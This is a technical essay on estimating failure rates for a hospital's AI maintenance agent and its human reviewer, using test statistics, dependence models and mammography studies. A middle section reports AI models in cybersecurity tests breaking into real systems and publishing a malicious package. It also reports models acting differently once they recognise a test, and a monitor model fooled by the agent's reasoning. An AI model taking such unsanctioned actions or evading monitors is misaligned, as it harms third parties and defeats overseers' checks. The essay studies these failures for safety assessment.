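Suppose an agent completes *n* tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

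upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and representative of the real work.

The hospital wants its agent to cut off a ward no more than once in two years. At 300 actions a week, that is once in 31,200 actions, and showing it by testing alone would take about 94,000 error-free trials, or six years of ordinary work. A simulated network could run 1,000 trials a day and finish in about three months, but the claim would then depend on how closely the simulation resembles the hospital.

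Tests reveal a bad agent much sooner than they confirm a good one. An agent that is wrong once in 100 proposals would cut off a ward about three times a week. A reviewer who caught 70 percent of its errors would still let through nearly one a week. A thousand trials are enough to show that this agent falls far short of the target, with or without the reviewer.

Testing cannot feasibly confirm very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that standard statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night.

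Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of faults found and fixed, still require excessive testing. Running several separately written programs side by side helps only to the extent that they fail independently, and showing that they do would require a similar amount of testing.

In the same period, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a Bayesian version of the argument. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and sees *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *n* will also be free of failures is only about one half. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

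Evidence from outside the tests can support a stronger claim than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 clean trials would support on their own. Suppose the record of similar agents makes the hospital 90 percent sure that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, with a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. An agent with the lower rate would complete 3,000 clean trials about 74 percent of the time, and one with the higher rate about 5 percent. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of the higher rate falls from 10 percent to about 0.7 percent.

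A hospital that started with even odds would then put the chance of the higher rate at 6 percent. The calculation also assumes that no rate in between is possible, and 3,000 trials could not rule out a rate of 1 in 3,000. A safety case that uses prior evidence therefore has to show where that evidence came from, since most of the critics' questions will be about it.

Engineers can also restrict what the AI can do. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on AI in nuclear plants, Bye (2026) points out that a developer may be pleased with 94 percent correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates around one in a million. Bye suggests limiting the AI's inputs and outputs and basing the safety claim on conventional backup systems. For example, if the hospital's agent has no permission to restart the servers behind intensive care, engineers don't need 94,000 trials to show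 that it won't restart them.

### What counts as a failure, and as a trial

Some of the failures recorded in a test come from errors in the test itself. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve language models answered 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve missed the same 107. A newer model audited the answer keys and judged 65 of those 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their benchmarks because an earlier study had found errors in them, and the agents' accuracy rose significantly on the remaining tasks. A hospital that finds ten failures in 1,000 tests should check all ten by hand, along with a sample of the passes, before reporting a failure rate of 1 percent.

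The remaining 42 medical questions illustrate Butler and Finelli's point about independence. If the models' errors had been independent, all twelve would have missed only about one question in common, even if each had missed half the questions.

Most of an agent's mistakes may also fall outside *a*, which covers only actions that would cut off a ward. A misspelt log entry, for example, is an error but would not count. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes agent failures as mostly benign, with a few catastrophes among them. The review adds that decisions about deploying an agent can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge, so a safety case should state all three next to the rate.

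Agents can also give different results on the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

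The hospital's agent gets one try at each action, so the single-try figure corresponds to *a*. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. This makes the test harder for models than a random sample of easy questions.

Passing a test is stronger evidence of reliability when an agent behaves consistently from run to run. Suppose two agents each fail on 1 percent of runs. The first always fails on the same few tasks, so testing each task once will find them, and the hospital can stop assigning it those tasks. The second fails at random on 1 percent of its runs of every task. It would have a 99 percent chance of passing a single test of the nightly server restart, but a 97 percent chance of failing at least once over a year of restarts.

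Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of runs, its consistency score for that task is (2*p̂* − 1)², so four successes out of five give a score of only 0.36. Scores were low or modest for all 15 models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The hospital should therefore test each maintenance job several times and in several wordings.

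Repeated runs of one job are not independent trials, and neither are the steps of one long session. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated by a language model. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The paper describes a published run in which an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

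An agent that mistakes one server for another at the start of a shift may make several bad proposals in a row. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 test proposals came from 200 sessions of five, and errors within a session have a correlation of 0.25. The standard correction divides the number of proposals by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25, which is 2, so the 1,000 proposals give about as much information about the error rate as 500 independent ones would.

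The tests also have to cover the software around the model. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A hospital that tested only the model would miss this kind of failure.

### When an assumption about the setting is false

The 3/*n* rule requires tests that represent real use, but testers may be wrong about what their tests represent. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and neither Anthropic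 nor its testing partner knew. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In August Anthropic found a seventh run in records that the first search had missed.

A failure rate averaged over many tests can hide a rare situation in which the model fails most of the time. Six failures in 141,006 runs is only about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, in an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. That rate is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, saw unsanctioned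 actions from the same model in 9 of 43 runs.

An assessor can allow for such situations with a weighted average. If a share *q* of real demands arises in conditions that the tests left out, then

*a* = (1 − *q*) × tested rate + *q* × rate in untested conditions.

Suppose 2 percent of the hospital's proposals arise in untested conditions, and the agent is wrong on 30 percent of those. If the agent's error rate in tested conditions is 1 percent, *a* becomes about 1.6 percent. If the tested rate is 0.01 percent, *a* becomes about 0.61 percent, 61 times the tested rate. Untested conditions therefore matter most for the agents with the best test results.

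Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it saw them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had been misinformed and appeared to believe what they were told. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' own statements.

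Under either explanation, the earlier tests did not cover the situation. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The hospital's testers might similarly assume that a backup server is always running, because it always runs in their simulation. If the real backup is away for repair one night, a restart that was harmless in every test could cut off a ward.

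### Shared faults, new versions and recognisable tests

Every copy of a model has the same faults. In one of the cybersecurity exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. If ten hospitals use one model, they may all lose a ward in the same week because of the same misunderstanding. Sharing a model does not change the average failure rate, but it makes failures cluster, as the variance formula showed.

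Shared faults also weaken the case for replacing the human reviewer with a second model. Anthropic tested a monitor built on another Claude model against the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the setting as simulated, and about 50 percent when researchers removed that reasoning. Multiplying the two models' error rates would have greatly overstated the protection.

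A new version of the model can make old test results misleading. In the simulated exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22 percent of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. The rate fell from 82 percent for Mythos 5 to 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has reservations about using these results to rank its models precisely, but the results don't support assuming that each update is at least as safe as the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also says that one of its limitations is that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale.

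An assessor can still use results from the previous version of the AI by giving them less weight. If the hospital judges that each old trial is worth a tenth of a new one, 30,000 error-free old trials count as 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, as counting the old trials in full would be.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. Test results could make a model look too safe, if it is more careful when it expects to be graded, or too dangerous. In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. They might have held back on a real network, but a simulation can't confirm that.

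The hospital can check for a difference by having the agent propose actions on the live network for a few weeks without carrying them out. If engineers judge 3 percent of these proposals dangerous, compared with 1 percent in the tests, either the tests were too easy or the agent behaved differently during them.

### A range for *a*

The hospital can now turn its ten failures in 1,000 tests into a range for the true failure rate. It starts from the tested rate of 1 percent and, for each gap, states how many times lower or higher the true rate could plausibly be.

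| Gap between the tests and real use | Divide by | Multiply by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 1,000 related proposals counted as 500 trials | 2.5 | 2.1 | Calculated from an assumed correlation |
| Grading errors | 2 | 1.2 | Judgement, informed by the audit in *From Small to Large* |
| Untested conditions | 1 | 3 | Assumes 7 percent of proposals with a 30 percent error rate |
| New version of the model | 2 | 2 | Judgement, informed by the simulated exercise of Anthropic |
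| Different behaviour under test | 1.5 | 2 | Assumed |

Multiplying all the upward factors gives an error rate of about 30 percent, but that would require everything to go wrong at once. If the gaps are unrelated, it is better to square the logarithm of each factor, add the squares, take the square root and convert back. This gives a combined factor of about 4 downwards and 5 upwards, so *a* lies between about 0.25 and 5 percent. But the gaps may be related, since an update can create new conditions that nobody has tested, so a cautious assessor would also check whether the decision would still hold at 30 percent.

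More tests of the same kind would narrow this range only slightly. With ten times as many trials and the same share of failures, it would run from about 0.3 to 4.5 percent, because most of the width comes from uncertainty that repeating the tests does not reduce. The hospital would learn more by running the agent with a server missing, or by keeping the same model version for a year.

The factor of 3 for untested conditions suits an agent with a tested rate near 1 percent. For an agent with a tested rate of 1 in 10,000, the same assumption about untested conditions would add about 2 percentage points, which is 200 times the tested rate. For such an agent, the assessor should use the weighted average instead of a multiplier.

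Whether to keep the reviewer can depend on where in the range the true error rate lies. At 0.25 percent, the agent makes two or three bad proposals in 1,000. The reviewer in the earlier example caused 8 failures by interfering with good proposals, so the hospital would be worse off with that reviewer than without, even if the reviewer caught every bad proposal. At 5 percent, the agent makes 50 bad proposals, and a reviewer who missed 70 percent of them would still prevent 15 failures.

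### Guesses on both sides

A critic can object that three of the five rows are judgements and that the other two depend on assumptions. No experiment has measured how much a maintenance agent's error rate changes when the agent recognises a test, and the table would look just as plausible with a 4 in place of the 2. An analyst could choose large upward factors to argue for keeping the reviewer or small ones to argue for removing the reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

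Leaving the factors out would still mean setting each of them to 1, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. The human estimates are no more certain, since those from the three analysts who rated the missing schedule differently span a factor of 34, while the range for *a* spans a factor of about 21.

People also perform differently in tests than in practice. The radiologists in the mammography study missed cancers 2.5 times as often in the clinic as in the laboratory. That factor is larger than the one in the table for an AI that recognises a test.

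The hospital can improve its estimate of the agent's error rate more easily than its estimate of its engineers' miss rate. It can run the agent through thousands of trials in a week, repeat a case exactly and change one detail at a time. Measuring the engineers' miss rate takes months, because the errors planted to test them have to stay rare. However, an update might double the agent's error rate overnight, while an engineer's miss rate is unlikely to change that quickly.

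Bye argues that the requirements for verifying a system should not depend on the technology inside it, and the same principle applies to the human reviewer. If the assessor gives the agent an error range of 0.25 to 5 percent and the reviewer a single miss rate of 0.16, the agent will look unpredictable only because someone examined it more closely. For both, the assessor should ask how the tests differed from the real job and set the factors before seeing which arrangement they favour.

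## Combining human and AI error

With estimates of *a*, *m* and *w*, the hospital can calculate how often the reviewed system will fail. A failure happens if the agent is wrong and the reviewer lets the error through, which has probability *am*. It also happens if the agent is right and the reviewer turns the good proposal into a failure, which has probability (1 − *a*)*w*. No proposal can fail in both ways, so the probabilities add:

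failure rate with a reviewer = *am* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Without the reviewer, the failure rate is *a*. The reviewer therefore lowers it only if

*a*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *a*)*w*.

The left side is the rate of failures the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the rate of failures the reviewer causes.

Suppose the agent is wrong in 1 of every 100 proposals, and the reviewer misses 1 in 10 errors and causes a failure on 1 in 1,000 good proposals. The failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.002, so review cuts failures from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500.

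The hospital then buys a much better agent, which is wrong once in 10,000 proposals. Its engineers now almost never see a bad proposal and start to miss half of them, while *w* stays the same. The failure rate becomes 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.00105. That is half the old rate, but ten times the new agent's rate alone. The engineers prevent one failure in every 20,000 proposals and cause one in every 1,000.

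Solving the condition for *a* shows how unreliable an AI has to be before a given reviewer is worth having:

*a* > *w* / (1 − *m* + *w*).

The engineer who misses one error in ten helps if the agent is wrong more than about once in 900 proposals, but an engineer who misses half helps only if the agent is wrong more than about once in 500.

The failure rate can also be written as *w* + *a*(*m* − *w*). Even with a perfect agent, the reviewed system would still fail at rate *w*, so once the agent is good, the hospital gains little from improving it further. To justify reviewing the better agent, the hospital would have to bring *w* below 1 in 20,000, perhaps by requiring a second engineer to confirm any rejection of an urgent repair.

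This comparison treats all failures as equally harmful. If the failures the reviewer prevents are on average more than 20 times as harmful as those the reviewer causes, the reviewer reduces total harm even with the better agent. A hospital could argue this if bad commands tend to cut off intensive care and wrongly blocked repairs tend to cut off an outpatient clinic. It would need evidence about both kinds of failure, and its safety case would have to make a claim about harm instead of the failure rate.

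*PSA Integration* identifies the AI's reliability and the operator's automation bias as the two factors that dominate the uncertainty in such calculations, but does not include *w* among them. With the better agent, doubling *w* would add 0.001 to the failure rate, while doubling either *a* or *m* would add only about 0.00005.

### Cases that are hard for both

Multiplying the average of *a* by the average of *m* gives the wrong answer if the agent and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half the hospital's proposals concern well-documented servers, where the agent is wrong 0.1 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 2 percent of errors. The other half concern badly documented servers, where the agent is wrong 1.9 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 18 percent. The averages are 1 percent and 10 percent, and their product is 0.001. But the true rate of unnoticed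 errors is

½ × 0.001 × 0.02 + ½ × 0.019 × 0.18 = 0.00172.

The difference of 0.00072 is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In general,

average of *am* = average *a* × average *m* + covariance of *a* and *m*.

Whether an assessor needs this correction depends on how the hospital measured *m*. In this example, 19 of every 20 errors the agent makes are on badly documented servers. A random sample of its errors would give a miss rate of 17.2 percent, and 0.01 × 0.172 is the correct rate of unnoticed errors. If the hospital instead planted errors evenly across all servers, it would measure a miss rate of 10 percent, and the safety case would understate the rate of unnoticed errors by more than 40 percent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes reporting the ratio of these two miss rates, which is 1.72 here. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the reviewer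 fail independently.

Splitting the cases can also change the decision. With *w* at 0.001, review lowers the failure rate on badly documented servers from 0.019 to 0.0044, but raises it on well-documented servers from 0.001 to 0.00102. The hospital could stop reviewing proposals for well-documented servers, which make up half the total, without having more failures.

Software engineers encountered this problem when running several separately written versions of a program side by side, the approach that Butler and Finelli criticised. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such versions fail independently only if the share of programmers whose version would fail is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, the chance that two versions fail together is the square of the average share plus the variance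 of the share across inputs. Variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 versions of one program failed independently. Each version went through a million tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle, and many failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence for the problem they studied. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites two 2026 repeats of the experiment with AI coding agents, which also found substantial shared failure.

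A person and an AI differ more than two programmers do, so their covariance can be negative. Suppose the reviewer knows the badly documented servers well and misses only 2 percent of errors there but 18 percent on the others. The averages are still 1 and 10 percent, but the rate of unnoticed errors falls to 0.00028, about a sixth of the previous figure. The hospital can't tell from the average miss rate alone which of these two reviewers it has.

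### Computer-aided mammography

Researchers at City University in London applied this reasoning to a computer tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and the human reader who then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) began with a model in which the reader and the tool search separately and the reader then judges whatever either has found. They abandoned it because nobody could be sure that readers worked that way. A reader might search less carefully, or judge a feature differently, because of what the tool had marked.

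Their second model makes no assumption about how the tool affects the reader. For patients with cancer, it uses the probability that the reader fails when the tool has failed and the probability that the reader fails when the tool has succeeded. These correspond to *m* and *w*. For each class of case, the model combines them with the tool's failure rate using the formula at the start of this section.

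Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented but realistic numbers.

| Cancers | Share in practice | Tool fails | Reader fails if tool fails | Reader fails if tool succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Difficult | 10% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The reader misses 18.9 percent of all cancers. Making the tool ten times more reliable on easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7 percent, because the reader does almost as well on them without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are nine times rarer, lowers it to 17.1 percent. An AI developer who tried only to lower the tool's average error rate might work on the easy cases and barely reduce the share of cancers missed.

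The tool in this example could not replace the reader, even though it fails on only about 10 percent of cancers, because real tools of this kind also mark most healthy patients. In the test set for the experiment described next, 73 percent of healthy cases carried marks.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers judge 60 cases with the CAD tool's marks and 19 other readers judge the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, chosen so that the tool failed on 20.

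| What the tool did | Number of cancers | Missed without the tool | Missed with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 54% | 79% |

These figures separate two sources of dependence. Readers without the tool missed 32 percent of all cancers but 43 percent of those the tool had failed on. They had not seen its output, so the 11-percentage-point increase comes from cancers that were hard for both. Readers with the tool missed 61 percent of the same cancers. The further 18 points may come from the tool's influence, since readers had learned that a mammogram without marks was usually normal. An assessor who assumed independence would use 32 percent and predict only about half of the joint failures.

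The estimate of the tool's influence is uncertain. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the tool also missed more of the cancers it had marked correctly than the other readers did, although that difference could be due to chance. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers with the tool still missed 67 percent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46 percent for readers without it.

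The tool's effect also varied between readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the tool. The trial had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis found that, with the tool, the 44 less discriminating readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most discriminating readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The researchers set the cut-offs for these groups after seeing the data, and one group had only six readers, so another trial would have to confirm the result. If it holds, a hospital that gave its hardest cases to its best reviewers could lose some of the benefit by showing them the AI's answer.

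### THERP's levels of dependence

Assessors who have no data on joint failures often use the dependence formulas in THERP, the 1983 method described earlier. They start with the probability *k* that a person would fail at a task if nothing had gone wrong before it. They then choose one of five levels of dependence on the previous failure, according to how close the two tasks are in time, place and function. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas, and the table shows their results for a reviewer with *k* = 0.1. The last column assumes *a* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.001.

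| Dependence | Probability of failing after an earlier failure | Reviewer's miss rate | Failure rate with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.0020 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0024 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0033 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0065 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0110 |

The assessor's choice of dependence level changes the result more than fivefold. Under complete dependence, the reviewer catches none of the agent's errors and still causes failures, so the system does worse than the agent alone.

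Yang and Park show that all five formulas are versions of *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*, where *d* is the degree of dependence. THERP sets *d* to 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 percent. Its handbook gives no basis for these values and recommends revising them as data become available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

An assessor who has data can calculate *d* directly, as

*d* = (miss rate on the AI's errors − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

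The hospital missed 17.2 percent of the agent's real errors. With *k* at 10 percent, this gives a *d* of 8 percent, between low and moderate. The mammogram readers missed 32 percent of cancers unaided and 61 percent of those on which the tool they were using had failed. This gives a *d* of about 43 percent, close to high.

Yang and Park did a similar calculation for student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, *d* ranged from 20 to 100 percent, far above THERP's value for low dependence. But each estimate came from only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and they took *k* from SPAR-H instead of measuring it.

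Even with better values, the formulas would not suit a person who reviews an AI. Every formula gives a result between *k* and 1, so none can describe a reviewer who is especially good at catching the AI's errors. The formulas also adjust only the miss rate, so the assessor still needs a separate estimate of *w*. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. For example, no level lies between 50 and 100 percent, where a reviewer who approves almost everything would belong.

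The criteria for choosing a level of dependence are also a problem. The reviewer sees every proposal on the same screen, moments after the agent makes it, so judging by closeness in time and place would give a mistyped server name the same level as a restart that is dangerous only because of tonight's operation. With the restart, the two errors are linked mainly by the agent's summary, which misleads the reviewer too because it leaves out the operation.

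A newer NRC method, described in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022), accounts for this kind of influence through the ways the first failure changes the conditions for the second. The first failure may change the task, use up time or staff that the second action needs, or leave people with a wrong picture of the situation. For a wrong picture, the method's quick version adds a failure probability of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on how strongly the two tasks share a line of thought. If the hospital chose 0.3, the reviewer's miss rate would rise from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37.

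The analyst may leave out the extra probability if something would correct the wrong picture, such as information from a different source. The hospital could therefore argue for a lower miss rate if it put the operating schedule on the reviewer's screen. However, Kichline and colleagues designed the method for pairs of human failures, and its three values do not come from people who review AI.

### A safety argument built on independence

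Some arguments for combining people with AI multiply their failure rates. Chemical engineers do something similar in layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a hazardous event by the failure probability of each safeguard. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical failure probabilities of 0.01 for a control loop and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. Their product, 0.001, is valid only if the fault that disables the control loop does not also mislead the operator.

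Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies similar reasoning to laboratory safety. On LabSafety Bench, current models identified fewer than 70 percent of laboratory hazards, and the benchmark's developers concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy. Radpour objects that this conclusion treats the AI as if it worked alone. An AI that checks a researcher's work can make the laboratory safer even if it misses many hazards, because an accident then requires both to miss the same hazard.

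Radpour's table gives three examples, each calculated by multiplying the researcher's miss rate by the AI's. A researcher who notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI that notices 60 percent together miss 8 percent. If the AI notices 70 percent, they miss 6 percent. If the researcher is tired and notices only half the hazards, the researcher and the 70 percent AI together miss 15 percent.

A researcher who misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI that misses 30 percent could together miss anywhere from 0 to 20 percent if their failures are not independent. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss about 15 percent. The AI would then reduce missed hazards by about 5 percentage points, not the 14 in the table.

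Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous situation and recommends that benchmarks measure them, but also asserts that an AI adviser's errors are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, mainly because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. Errors with different causes can still be correlated. For example, an alert researcher and an AI trained on the manuals may both miss a hazard that appears in no manual.

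The table also assumes that researchers act on every correct warning and stay just as careful once they have the AI. Even if researchers became much less careful, the pair could still do better than a researcher alone. If the failures were independent and the AI noticed 70 percent of hazards, the researcher's own detection rate could fall from 80 percent to about 33 percent before the pair did worse than the researcher originally did alone. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 percent when doctors used AI support. This shows that a combination can work well, but it does not establish independence.

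Radpour's calculation has no equivalent of *w*, because Radpour treats a false alarm as a nuisance and a missed hazard as a potential catastrophe. This assumption is often reasonable when an AI warns a researcher, who can look again and carry on, but it does not hold when a hospital reviewer wrongly blocks an urgent repair.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The calculations so far have treated *a*, *m* and *w* as known. Suppose instead that the hospital's estimates for *a* and *m* are independent and lognormal, with medians of 0.01 and 0.1 and an error factor of 3 each. There is then a 90 percent chance that *a* lies between 0.0033 and 0.03.

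The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. The error factor of *am* is therefore

exp √[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)²] ≈ 4.7.

The rate of unnoticed errors has a median of 0.001 and a 90 percent range from about 0.0002 to 0.0047. The range is about 0.0045 wide, compared with 0.027 for the agent alone, so the hospital can predict the number of failures within narrower limits. But the rate is less certain in relative terms, because the top of the range is 22 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for the agent alone.

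Including *w* requires a simulation, because no simple formula gives the percentiles of a sum of lognormal quantities. A spreadsheet is enough:

1. Draw three independent random numbers *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ from the standard bell curve. In most spreadsheets, NORM.S.INV(RAND()) produces one.
2. Set *a* = 0.01 × exp(0.668*z*₁), *m* = 0.1 × exp(0.668*z*₂) and *w* = 0.001 × exp(0.668*z*₃). The figure 0.668 is ln 3 divided by 1.645, which gives each an error factor of 3. Replace any *m* above 1 with 1.
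3. Calculate *am* + (1 − *a*)*w* and note whether it is lower than *a*.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 500th and 9,500th values are the ends of the 90 percent range.

The table shows approximate results for this case and two others. For an error factor of 10, the multiplier in step 2 is 1.4. A lognormal distribution with a median of 0.5 would often exceed 1, so the last row applies the error factor to the odds of a miss instead. This keeps *m* mostly between 0.25 and 0.75.

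| Medians and error factors | Agent alone: mean (90% range) | With reviewer: mean (90% range) | Chance that the reviewer lowers the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.01, *m* = 0.1, *w* = 0.001; all 3 | 0.0125 (0.0033–0.03) | 0.0028 (0.0009–0.0064) | 99% |
| The same, but 10 for *w* | 0.0125 (0.0033–0.03) | 0.0042 (0.0006–0.012) | 92% |
| *a* = 0.0001, *m* = 0.5, *w* = 0.001; all 3 | 0.00013 (0.00003–0.0003) | 0.0013 (0.0004–0.003) | Under 1% |

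In the first row, the mean with the reviewer is 0.0028, but putting the medians into the formula gives 0.002. A safety case with a target for the mean therefore can't just use the medians.

The hospital can tell which arrangement is better even though the ranges in the first row overlap. The same *a* applies to both arrangements, so when the agent turns out worse than expected, failures rise with and without the reviewer, and the reviewer still lowers the rate in 99 percent of the draws. The assessor should therefore compare the arrangements within each draw and report how often the reviewer helps.

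How well the hospital knows *w* largely determines whether adding the reviewer raises or lowers relative uncertainty. With an error factor of 3 for *w*, the top of the range is about 7 times the bottom, slightly less than for the agent alone. With an error factor of 10, the top is about 20 times the bottom. Few studies measure harmful overrides, so the larger error factor will often be more realistic. With the better agent in the last row, adding the reviewer makes the failure rate higher and, in absolute terms, more uncertain.

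The estimates for *a* and *m* may also be wrong in the same direction. For example, both are too low if the test jobs were too easy for the agent and the engineers. These are errors in the hospital's knowledge of the average rates, which are separate from the covariance between cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the error factor of *am* rises from 4.7 to 6.7, and with a correlation of 1 it reaches 9. The estimates can also be wrong in opposite directions if engineers relax when the agent is good and become alert when it is bad. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the error factor to 3. The simulation can include a correlation *r* by using *rz*₁ + √(1 − *r*²)*z*₂ in place of *z*₂.

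An assessor who cannot defend a lognormal distribution can use ranges alone. Wen describes credal networks, which replace each probability with an interval. If the intervals are the 90 percent ranges from the first row, the worst combination for the reviewer is *a* = 0.0033, *m* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.003, which would give a failure rate of 0.004, higher than the agent's own. So the ranges alone do not prove that the reviewer helps, although this combination is very unlikely if the three estimates are independent.

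### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

The formula is a small fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The loss of a ward's connection is at the top of the hospital's tree. An OR gate below it leads to two AND gates, one for a wrong proposal that the reviewer misses and one for a right proposal that the reviewer turns into a failure. Engineers can add further branches, such as a crash in the software that delivers the reviewer's answer.

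Fault trees become awkward when one condition affects several branches. A Bayesian network handles this with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect under every combination of its causes. In the hospital example, one arrow would run from "badly documented server" to the agent's error and another to the reviewer's miss. The network would then give the correct rate of 0.00172 without a separate correction for covariance. It can also be used to infer causes from effects. If a bad proposal got past the reviewer, there is a 99 percent chance that it concerned a badly documented server.

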